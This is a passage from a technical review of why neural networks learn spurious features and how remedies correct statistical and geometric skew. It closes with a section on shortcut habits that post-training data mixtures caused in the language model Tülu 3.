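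Qiu and colleagues had already found a similar delay in experiments with harder features. A parity function multiplies several ±1 inputs together, so XOR is, up to sign, a parity of two. In one of their tasks, the true feature was a parity of ten inputs and the spurious feature was a parity of four. Their networks, also trained on fresh data, learned the true feature perfectly even at p = 0.99, but took longer to do so. The delay hardly changed with p up to a threshold, then rose steeply.

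Their explanation starts from a network that has learned the spurious feature as well as possible and nothing else. It gives each majority example a probability p of being correct, so the remaining error, which drives learning, is 1 − p. For a minority example the remaining error is p. Averaged over the data, this comes to 2p(1 − p), compared with ½ for an untrained network. The push toward the true feature is therefore

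4p(1 − p)

times what it would be without the correlation, or 36% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.99.

Networks sometimes learn spurious and true features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this with staircase functions, in which learning a simple part of the rule helps with learning the next part. After training, the spurious feature faded from the network's internal representation when p was around 0.6, but remained at higher values of p.

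### What makes a feature simple

Qiu and colleagues point out that their data satisfy the five constraints on easy-to-learn tasks, though one constraint may fail for some features. But a parity of ten inputs is not easy to learn, and the constraints rule out simplicity bias only for linear classifiers. In the XOR task, unequal counts and unequal simplicity act together.

For parities, the two combine as a product. With n inputs, each extra input in a parity shrinks its gradient at the start of training by a factor of about √n, and an imperfect correlation multiplies the spurious feature's gradient by 2p − 1. Suppose n = 100 and the true parity has two more inputs than the spurious one. Ignoring constants, the true parity's gradient is a hundred times smaller before the correlation is taken into account, so the spurious feature has the larger gradient at the start for any p above 0.505. Fazla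 and Hashemi derived a condition of the same form for very wide networks, with feature strengths in place of parity sizes.

A short review in *Position* (2026) describes evidence for a more general order, in which networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then differences in covariance, and only later more complicated statistics. The XOR task fits this order well, because the third number has a different average in each class, while the first two differ between classes only in their covariance. The review also raises the possibility that networks are really biased toward patterns that occur unusually often, and that simple patterns happen to be common. Simplicity bias and statistical skew would then be partly the same thing.

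What counts as a simple feature also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon on images of handwritten digits that contain a spurious pixel. Muon is an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

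The architecture matters as well. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers (the architecture behind language models) and simpler fully connected networks on noisy parities. The transformers coped better with noise, but the fully connected networks were better at learning long parities, which the transformers struggled with even when given a great deal of data. Paren did not match the networks for size, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

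*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections. The shortcut's list of corrections grows with the data, so enough data favors the true rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right on 90% of examples (p = 0.9), correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter description after about 2,100 examples. At p = 0.99, it takes about 12,400 examples. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

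Paren found that transformers trained for a fixed number of steps sometimes did worse with more distinct examples. Their training accuracy was also low, so they had not finished learning. The effect shrank but did not vanish when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The two findings are compatible because a compression argument describes the best solution for a given amount of data, not how long gradient descent takes to find it.

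A network can learn a feature that does not affect its predictions. In Shah and colleagues' task, which stacks a digit and a photograph in each image, predictions depended only on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits that task and reports that the top-ranked components of trained networks generally respond to the photograph too.

### Larger networks and memorised minorities

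A network with spare capacity can also fit the minority by memorising it. Memorisation is central to Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 explanation of why larger models can do worse on small groups.

On the celebrity portraits with the reweighted loss, the narrowest network could not fit all the training data, but its worst-group error was only 25.6%, compared with more than 60% for a large network. On the bird photographs, the best model used 90 random features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. No model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%.

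In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, each example that a classifier memorises through noise features adds a roughly fixed amount to its squared weight norm. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that relies on the true feature, which is noisy in this setting, has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set. When the minority is small enough, the second classifier therefore has the larger norm. They proved that, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without noise features, reweighted training can keep worst-group error below one quarter.

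The harm from model size depends on reweighting. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more widely, on image and text networks of different depths and widths. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better, most consistently when they were pretrained. Reweighting helps a small model because the model cannot fit every example, and the weights affect which ones it fits. A large enough model can fit every example regardless of the weights, so extra size removes the benefit of reweighting, which ordinary training never had.

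In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved that adding random nonlinear features always improves predictions for the minority in their model, whereas overparameterising a purely linear model could make those predictions worse. Sagawa and colleagues studied a different problem, so the two results only seem to conflict. In the data of Maity, Roy and colleagues, the two groups follow different rules and have identically distributed inputs, so there is no background that fits the majority and offers an easier alternative to the true rule.

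In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier at p = 0.9 with a spurious feature five times as large as the true one. They compared training with and without noise features that the classifier could use to memorise examples. Without noise features, the classifier relied on the spurious feature first, then shifted to the true one and classified new minority examples correctly. It never made that shift when noise features were present, because it memorised the minority training examples instead. They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which is close to the theorem of Puli and colleagues.

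Capacity is therefore harmful here only if the inputs contain details that identify individual examples and training repeats those examples. The XOR analysis uses fresh batches, which rules this out, so it probably understates the risk on a finite dataset.

Deep networks seem to memorise minority examples in a small set of neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that these neurons account for much of the accuracy on minority training examples, and that disturbing them barely affects the majority. The XOR network also used separate units to fit its minority, but those units had learned the true rule. Finding such neurons is therefore not enough to show whether a network has memorised its minority examples or learned the rule, and one has to test it on new minority examples to find out.

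### A task where imbalance helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang found that a stronger correlation between the shortcut and the label can help a network learn the true feature, unlike in the results described so far. Their inputs were sequences of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and it matched the label in a fraction p of the 16,384 training examples.

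They trained small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads (the parts that select which inputs to combine). They trained each setting 30 times with different random seeds. A run counted as a success if it ever reached 100% accuracy on 2,048 test sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Network | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
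| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Their explanation, shortcut saturation, is that at p = 0.9 the network learns the shortcut quickly, so the loss and gradients on majority examples fall almost to zero. Most of the remaining training signal then comes from the misclassified minority. With a second layer, the network can learn the true rule while the first layer still encodes the shortcut. With only one layer, both must use the same weights, and the network keeps relying on the shortcut. At p = 0.5 the network never learns a strong shortcut, so this saturation does not occur.

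Several observations fit this account. In two-layer networks at p = 0.9, attention first settled on the largest number and later spread out in the runs that succeeded. With two heads, one learned the shortcut, and a head first implemented the true rule around epoch 960 on average, compared with epoch 3,200 with a single head per layer.

The gradient measurements are weaker evidence. In the one-layer, one-head networks at p = 0.9, the minority gradient ended up 8.8 times as large as the majority gradient. There are nine majority examples for every minority example, so the two groups' gradients cancel at a ratio of about nine, as one would expect in a network stuck on the shortcut. In two-layer, two-head networks the ratio averaged 16.8, which is above nine, but it was measured at the end of training, when most of these networks had already found the rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that the reorganisation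 increased the ratio, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

According to Qiu and colleagues' calculation, saturation also reduces the total push toward the true feature. At p = 0.9, once the network has fully learned the shortcut, the minority's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.09, while the majority's falls from 0.45 to 0.09. It is therefore hard to see how saturation alone could raise the success rate from 0% to 77%.

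The choice of shortcut suggests another explanation: learning it may have been a first step toward the true rule, as in a staircase function. Both require the network to learn which numbers are odd. At p = 0.5 no single number predicts the label, so the network has no simple signal from which to learn this. Chou and Hoang measured how well attention heads encoded whether numbers were odd or even in the two-layer, two-head networks at p = 0.9. The score was already 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest, and 0.86 when the networks reached the true rule, against a maximum of 0.87. Adding a marker to the sequence that matched the label equally often, but was unrelated to odd and even, would help to separate the two explanations.

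The result also depends on the weight decay, the task and the range of integers. With stronger weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at p = 0.9 still reached 100%, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the shortcut, and only six kept the true rule. When the task was to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, with the largest number again as the shortcut, a one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, more often than any two-layer network. When the integers ran only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs even at p = 0.5.

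### Why the outcomes differ

The studies differ in the size of the minority, the length of training, and how hard the true feature is to learn.

| Setting | Minority share | Training | Outcome for the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | Below 1/log d | Fresh data, about log(d)/η steps | Not learned |
| Same network, simulations | Fixed and large enough | Fresh data, past step 500 or so | Learned, shortcut kept |
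| Qiu and colleagues, parities | As low as 1% | Fresh data, until learned | Learned late |
| Chou and Hoang, two layers, two heads | 10% | Fixed data, 60,000 steps | Learned in 77% of runs |
| Same task, one layer, one head | 10% | Fixed data, 60,000 steps | Never learned |

The first three rows are consistent with one another. When the minority is smaller, the network learns the true feature later, and whether it ends up using that feature depends on when training stops. Statistical skew also causes a delay in a linear classifier, but there it affects how fast the spurious feature loses influence, not whether the classifier learns the invariant feature at all.

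The transformers fit this pattern less well, mainly because they failed for a different reason at p = 0.5. The shortcut is uninformative there, so a run fails because the network has not learned the sum rule, not because of spurious correlation. The theory of Nagarajan and colleagues assumes that the invariant feature is readily available. This was closer to true with the smaller integers, and balanced data worked perfectly well there for the two-layer, two-head networks. Chou and Hoang also kept the training set size fixed, so they did not test balancing the groups by discarding data.

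Of these factors, depth has the least settled effect. One layer was not enough to learn the odd-even rule at p = 0.9, but less depth worked better in one of the remainder tasks, and the XOR network learned its rule with a single hidden layer.

A study of medical images suggests that a large network can also get stuck simply because an easy feature already fits most of the data. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer network to detect tumours in prostate tissue. It reached a test accuracy of 83.9% with ordinary stained slides, but only 76.4% with infrared images of the same tissue, which record its chemistry in ten channels. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, since accuracy rose to 83.2% when another network converted them into artificial stained slides.

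The infrared network had hardly learned to use spatial structure. Replacing each image with its average spectrum and retraining lowered performance by less than half a percentage point. Those average spectra were enough to fit 82.6% of the training data, which left little pressure to learn the shapes of cells and glands. Among the individual infrared channels, too, the more useful a channel's spectrum was by itself, the less a network trained on that channel relied on fine spatial detail.

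The chemistry of a tumour is a legitimate sign of disease, so this is not a clean case of a spurious correlation. But it resembles the third phase of the XOR analysis, in which examples that already fit stop pushing the network toward the harder feature. The network also had plenty of unused capacity, since removing weights or resetting whole layers harmed it less than it harmed the network trained on stained slides. It had a second feature available and enough layers to learn it, but it did not recover as Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers did.

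## Remedies and the skew each one corrects

If a classifier relies on the background because of unequal counts or unequal geometry, correcting that skew should reduce the reliance, while correcting the other should not. Applying each remedy therefore also tests the diagnosis. Nagarajan and colleagues suggested weight decay and oversampling for statistical skew and a modified max-margin classifier for geometric skew.

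### Weight decay and oversampling

Weight decay (or L2 regularisation) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss and needs no group labels. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend it because it makes gradient descent converge exponentially faster, so that training reaches the max-margin solution in a reasonable time.

The four-point dataset gives less reason for optimism. With B = 1 and the exponential loss, the equations for the two groups still separate, and the majority score r and minority score q settle where

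r·e^r = 2p/λ and q·e^q = 2(1 − p)/λ.

The table shows the resulting reliance on the background at p = 0.9, next to the values for ordinary training stopped at t = 1/λ.

| Penalty, λ | w_sp/w_inv with weight decay | w_sp/w_inv without it, at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With the penalty, the weights approach their final values exponentially fast, but those values are not the max-margin solution. A smaller penalty brings them closer to it but also slows the approach, so the penalty doesn't help gradient descent with fixed steps reach the max-margin solution faster. It would help a different solver, such as Newton's method, because it gives the loss a minimum at finite weights.

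Weight decay should not correct geometric skew either, because under that skew the max-margin classifier itself relies on the background. Puli and colleagues found that this reliance persisted under an L2 penalty in their linear task with noise features.

Weight decay can still matter on real images. Puli and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on the celebrity portraits varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best network came from epoch 13 of a run with a high learning rate and high weight decay, when the loss was still about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They suggest that high values make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing. This is nearly the opposite of the original argument that weight decay helps by bringing the classifier to the max-margin solution sooner.

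Oversampling corrects statistical skew more directly. It draws minority examples more often so that both groups contribute equally to the gradient. On the four points, this is the same as setting p = 0.5. The ceiling on the spurious weight, ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), is then zero, so the background never gains any weight.

Oversampling also works if it starts late. Suppose training runs at p = 0.9 until t = 100, when w_sp/w_inv is 0.26, and then switches to balanced sampling. The ratio falls to 0.08 after another 100 units of time and to 0.01 after 1,000. But oversampling requires group labels. Balance also isn't always best for a network that must still learn the true feature, as with the transformers that did better on unbalanced data.

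### Why the effect of weights wears off

Reweighting changes the gradient in the same way as oversampling, on average, and neither can move the max-margin boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains this for whole-number weights, which are equivalent to adding exact copies of an example, as in the duplication test.

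Other positive weights behave the same way. Under the exponential loss, an example with weight c and score u contributes

c·e^(−u) = e^(−(u − ln c)).

Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering its score by ln 100, or about 4.6. On separable data the scores grow without limit, so a fixed shift of 4.6 eventually becomes negligible. This argument doesn't apply to subsampling, because subsampling removes points altogether.

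Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights also lose their effect in nonlinear networks. They trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images the networks labelled "dog". A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

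Image networks trained with different weightings agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random initialization. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which remove some random variation. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that the weighting had a lasting effect.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation based on the implicit bias of gradient descent. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training but eventually converge.

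The worked example of geometric skew shows how long the benefit can last. It has equal numbers of majority examples at (y, 2y) and minority examples at (5y, −2y). The table gives w_sp/w_inv under the exponential loss when the groups have equal weight and when the minority has 100 times the majority's weight.

| Training time, t | Equal weights | Minority weighted 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
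| 100 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 |

At first the heavy weight pushes the classifier to use the background in reverse. Its reliance on the background then passes through zero and rises toward the same limit as before. The classifier correctly labels an ordinary majority animal moved to the other background, at (1, −2), until about t = 14,000 and mislabels it afterwards. Early stopping can therefore make reweighting appear to correct geometric skew.

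An L2 penalty can make the effect of importance weighting permanent by keeping the scores finite. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restored some of the importance weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the comparison of L2 regularisation and dropout on CIFAR-10, with the same result. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) likewise stress regularisation for group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group.

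Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this solution because the right amount of reweighting then depends on an apparently unrelated setting. The worked example shows this dependence. If the majority's weight is fixed at one half, the minority needs about 67 times that weight to bring the spurious weight to exactly zero when λ = 1, and about 21,000 times when λ = 0.1.

Wang and colleagues change the loss function instead. Their loss falls like 1/u^α for large scores, and for such heavy tails convergence to the max-margin direction breaks down. Gradient descent on separable data then approaches the direction that minimises

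Σ cᵢ / (yᵢ·w·xᵢ)^α

over all weight vectors of length 1 that classify the training set correctly. Here cᵢ is the weight of example i, so the weights affect even the final classifier.

In the worked example with α = 1, the final ratio w_sp/w_inv is 0.56 when the groups are weighted equally. Weighting the minority 25 to 1 brings the ratio to exactly zero, and 100 to 1 overshoots to −0.15. The groups have equal counts, so the factor of 25 corrects only the geometric skew. This factor is the square of the fivefold difference in distance from the boundary.

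Wang and colleagues also found that the standard weights can be too small. When one class is τ times as large as the other, the usual correction is to weight the small class by τ. In their analysis with α = 1, a weight of about τ³ made the error on balanced test data go to zero as the sample grew, while the max-margin classifier's error stayed at or above one eighth. In experiments on imbalanced CIFAR-10 classes and the celebrity portraits, the reweighted heavy-tailed loss beat reweighted cross-entropy (the multi-class form of the logistic loss) by up to 9% in test accuracy.

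### Larger margins for the minority

For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues proposed a balanced max-margin classifier, which makes the minority artificially harder to fit. Among weight vectors of length 1, it chooses the one that maximises

min( smallest y·(w·x) in the majority, c × smallest y·(w·x) in the minority ),

where c is a small positive constant. (Their appendix omits the label y.) This is equivalent to finding the smallest-norm classifier that scores every majority example at least 1 and every minority example at least 1/c. The two groups need different requirements, so the training set needs group labels.

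In the worked example, the requirements become

w_inv + 2w_sp ≥ 1 and 5w_inv − 2w_sp ≥ 1/c.

| c | w_inv | w_sp | w_sp/w_inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary max-margin) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 1.83 | −0.42 | −0.23 |

The classifier stops using the background at c = 1/5, which equals κ in this example. Nagarajan and colleagues require only that c be sufficiently small, but a value below 1/5 makes the classifier use the background in reverse. On real data κ is usually unknown, because computing it requires isolating the invariant features, so a developer would have to choose c by testing on examples with group labels.

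Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, built the same idea into a loss function for gradient descent:

ω·log(1 + e^ι·e^(−Δ·y·h(x))).

The weight ω, the additive term ι and the multiplier Δ can differ between groups. Once the scores are large, the loss is nearly ω·e^ι·e^(−Δ·y·h(x)). At that point ω and ι act only as weights, and their effect fades. Δ changes how fast the loss falls as the score grows, so a group with a small Δ needs a larger score to reach the same loss.

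Kini and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, only the multipliers affect the final direction of the weights. The solution approaches that of a max-margin problem in which the required score for each class or group is inversely proportional to its multiplier Δ. In their simulation of 100 examples, with 10% in the small class, once there were enough features to separate the data, multipliers gave a lower balanced error (the average of the two classes' error rates) than additive terms, which did no better than an ordinary max-margin classifier.

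But multipliers can harm the minority early in training. When the weights are zero, the gradient is the same as if each group were weighted by its Δ, so the group that should get a larger margin starts with less influence. With Δ = 1/5 for the minority in the worked example, the first step moves the weights in the direction (1, 0.8), whereas plain gradient descent would have given the background no weight. The ratio w_sp/w_inv is still about 0.15 at t = 100, although its limit is now zero.

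This leftover reliance comes from the same kind of delay that statistical skew causes, and oversampling removes it. If the minority also has five times the majority's weight, the two groups' gradients on the spurious background weight cancel at every training step, so that weight stays at exactly zero.

In a talk about the two skews, Nagarajan and colleagues also recommend combining oversampling, which addresses the statistical failure, with adjusting the scores, which addresses the geometric one. They add that oversampling tends to cause overfitting and that adjusting the scores helps only partly in high dimensions. The second limit may come from memorisation, since with enough noise features a network can meet a stricter requirement on its few minority examples without learning anything more about their shape.

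### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier can rely more on the background than on a perfect invariant feature. They therefore argue that training should give every example the same margin instead of maximising the smallest one.

In the linear task, requiring the same score b on every example gives one equation per example. If there are more examples than features, then with probability 1 the only solution has weight b on the invariant feature and zero on everything else. A classifier that used the background would score the two groups differently, and the noise features couldn't cancel that difference for every example.

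To move training toward such solutions, they designed losses that rise again when a score becomes too large, an approach they call margin control. One of them, the σ-damped loss, replaces the score m = y·h(x) in the logistic loss with

m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The damped expression rises with the score m until m is about 1.28 times the temperature T, then falls. The loss is therefore lowest when every example has this score. (The paper gives the score as 0.278T, but that is the expression's maximum value.) On the linear task, the damped loss gave nearly perfect test accuracy, while ordinary training had stayed below 40%.

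A simpler version, spectral decoupling, adds λ·h(x)² to the logistic loss. The table compares worst-group accuracy for both losses, ordinary training, and Just Train Twice, which trains a network, gives more weight to the examples it misclassified, and trains again. The researchers chose the settings using group labels in the validation data for the first three columns of results and only class labels for the last three.

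| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | CelebA, class labels only | Waterbirds, class labels only | CivilComments, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| σ-damped loss | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

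These are averages over only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than nine points between runs. But margin control beat ordinary training on all three datasets in both settings, and its lead over Just Train Twice was largest without group labels.

The theory behind it is narrower than these results might suggest. It assumes that the invariant feature has the same value in every example of a class, as if all cows were equally easy to recognise. In the worked example, where the minority is five times as far from the boundary, equal scores require

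w_inv + 2w_sp = 5w_inv − 2w_sp,

so w_sp = w_inv. That is exactly the max-margin classifier, with all of its reliance on the background. Uniform margins correct the skew that comes from memorising the minority through noise, but they don't correct a skew in how clearly the examples show the invariant feature.

### Whitening

Whitening changes the inputs but not the loss. In the squared-norm formula of Holstege and colleagues, Σ v_k²/λ_k, a direction with a large variance λ_k adds less to the norm for the same v_k. A fixed L2 penalty also penalizes these directions less. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the data until every λ_k is 1.

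The result is closely related to uniform margins. On centred data, the max-margin classifier after whitening solves

minimise (1/(n − 1)) Σ mᵢ² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every example,

where mᵢ is the score of example i toward its correct class. Any score above 1 now adds to the cost, so if a classifier can score every example exactly 1, the method chooses such a classifier.

Holstege and colleagues proved that whitening greatly reduces reliance on a large spurious feature when noise features outnumber examples. For their simulation settings, their formula gives limiting weights of 0.97 on the invariant feature and 0.004 on the spurious one. Although the spurious feature is five times as large, it contributes only about 2% as much as the invariant feature.

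They then whitened the last-layer features of trained networks and fitted a new linear layer to them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than without whitening and 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which gives each feature unit variance but leaves the features correlated. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious features are negation words.

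The method needs little computation and no labels for the spurious feature, but it assumes that the high-variance features are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not have high variance, and that they may help in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Whitening changes nothing in the worked example, because the max-margin weights (1/3, 1/3) already score every example exactly 1 and so also solve the whitened problem. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening doesn't address every reason a model might rely on a spurious feature. Their gains on Waterbirds suggest that the scale of the background features, or memorisation, caused part of the failure there.

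### Choosing which examples to keep

Balancing the groups by discarding examples normally requires group labels. Fazla and Hashemi developed a method that instead estimates which examples to keep based on how hard they are for a network to learn. It uses the average loss on an example during training as an easily computed proxy for how much the network has to memorise it.

The method separates the difficulty of being a minority example from the difficulty of recognising the bird. A single loss score would not distinguish them, because a minority example with an easily recognised bird can have a higher loss than a majority example with an unusual one.

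1. Train a first network to rely on the spurious feature. After each epoch, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which mostly come from the majority.
2. Freeze the first network and train a second one to supply what is missing from its predictions. This pushes the second network toward the invariant feature.
3. Record each example's average loss in both networks.
4. Keep the examples that were hard for the first network, since these probably belong to the minority.
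5. Fill the remaining places from the other examples, using their loss in the second network. If the subset is large, take the easiest ones, and if it is small, sample across all levels of difficulty.
6. Train an ordinary network on the chosen subset.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for ordinary training with balanced classes, training on a 10% subset chosen by this method, and training on a group-balanced random subset, which uses group labels. The spurious feature in the digit dataset is colour. MetaShift consists of photographs in different contexts, and UrbanCars-B shows cars with misleading backgrounds and objects.

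| Dataset | All data | Chosen 10% | Group-balanced 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

A 10% subset happens to suit Waterbirds, because the training set's 240 minority images are almost exactly half of the subset's 480. If the method finds them all, the groups are nearly equal in size, so correcting the counts and the number of distinct examples could explain most of the gain. This correction also lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%.

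Equal counts can't explain the 27-point rise in worst-group accuracy on the digits, where the minority makes up only 0.5% of the data and so at most 5% of a subset one tenth the size. Discarding most of the majority makes the rest easier to fit through the invariant feature, so a reduction in geometric skew may have contributed. This would agree with the experiments in which removing a few hard images with a spurious feature helped more than removing many easy ones. The method changes both counts and geometry, however, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

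### Group labels, validation data and retraining

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) interprets existing robustness methods as solutions to the two skews and compares them on image datasets. It identifies two problems that no loss function can fix. First, the group labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in the images, so a method can balance the labelled groups and leave other skews untouched. Second, methods that train without group labels still use a validation set to choose their settings, which assumes that developers know what shift to expect, and they rarely do.

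The validation data can matter a lot. When Puli and colleagues replaced its group labels with class labels, Just Train Twice lost 22 points on CelebA and did worse than ordinary training.

A remedy can also correct a classifier's predictions without making the network's features any safer to reuse. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained a network on the celebrity portraits with group DRO and reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They then froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for features from ordinary training. The new layer was trained on the same unequal groups, and gender was still easy to read from the features.

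Penalising the difference between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour raised the figure to 64.1%. Deng and colleagues point out that the test concerns the new layer and doesn't show that the original classifier relied on gender.

Rankings of remedies also depend on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) finds that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and advises developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. The last column of the table below therefore gives evidence for each remedy without ranking them.

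| Remedy | Skew it corrects | Group labels for training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Statistical in theory, with no gain on the four points at fixed steps | No | Large effect on CelebA, perhaps by limiting margins (Puli and colleagues) |
| Oversampling or reweighting the minority | Statistical; geometric only temporarily or with an L2 penalty | Yes | Class weights lost their effect after long training (Byrd and Lipton) |
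| Reweighting with a heavy-tailed loss | Both, if the weights are right | Yes | Up to 9% better than reweighted cross-entropy (Wang and colleagues) |
| Balanced margins or group multipliers | Geometric, with possible harm early in training | Yes | Proof for linear classifiers and simulations (Kini and colleagues) |
| Margin control | Geometric, when it comes from memorised noise | No | Better than ordinary training on three benchmarks (Puli and colleagues) |
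| Whitening | Geometric, when it comes from noise or a large spurious feature | No | Gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, none on MultiNLI (Holstege and colleagues) |
| Selection by memorisation | Both together | No | Gains on four image datasets with 10% of the data (Fazla and Hashemi) |

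## Data proportions and shortcuts in language models

Developers of an image benchmark can choose which animals appear on which backgrounds, but a language model's training data usually combine many collections, and nobody plans most of the resulting correlations. This is especially true of post-training, when developers teach a pretrained model to answer questions, write code or refuse requests. They often assemble a separate dataset for each skill, so any wording particular to one dataset becomes correlated with that skill.

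In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced some habits of the language model Tülu 3 to its training examples, all of which its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formally worded questions with code the user didn't ask for. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training examples, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

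A dataset can have this effect even if it is a tiny part of the training data. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples (0.02%) taught Tülu 3 who had made it, but it sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 too. Those 220 were the only examples about a model's identity, so the correlation between that kind of question and the answer "Ai2" was close to perfect.

### A stock phrase and a false premise

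Tülu 3 also tends to end its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have this pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems include the phrase. Murray and colleagues trained models on a grid of mixtures, varying how many of these examples had the phrase and how many came from the same collection with the phrase removed, while keeping the type of problem the same. Models never used the phrase if no training example contained it. Otherwise, they used it more often as the number of examples with it rose, and less often as the number without it rose.

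Neither skew is needed to explain this result. Nothing in a problem indicates whether the phrase should follow, so there is no invariant feature for the model to use instead. With a examples that have the phrase and b that don't, the average loss is lowest when the model's log-odds of using it are

ln(a/b),

which is about 2.6 for a share of 93%. A model that has fitted the data well simply reproduces the training frequency.

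Another of their experiments more closely resembles the cows and camels example. About 250 training questions ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format too. For example, its answer to one question was that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. The invariant feature is whether the person invented the thing, and the spurious feature is the form of the question. The 250 questions contain no minority group because every premise is false.

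Murray and colleagues varied the number of questions with false premises and added different numbers of questions with true premises and correct answers. Either removing false premises or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true facts, while they still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Both changes alter the number of distinct questions as well as the counts of true and false premises, so the trend could come from statistical skew, geometric skew or both. The 250 false-premise questions belonged to a dataset that teaches a model to push back. Removing the rest of that dataset, about 11,000 prompts, also made the models reject fewer true facts, so the ratio of true to false premises was not the only proportion that mattered.

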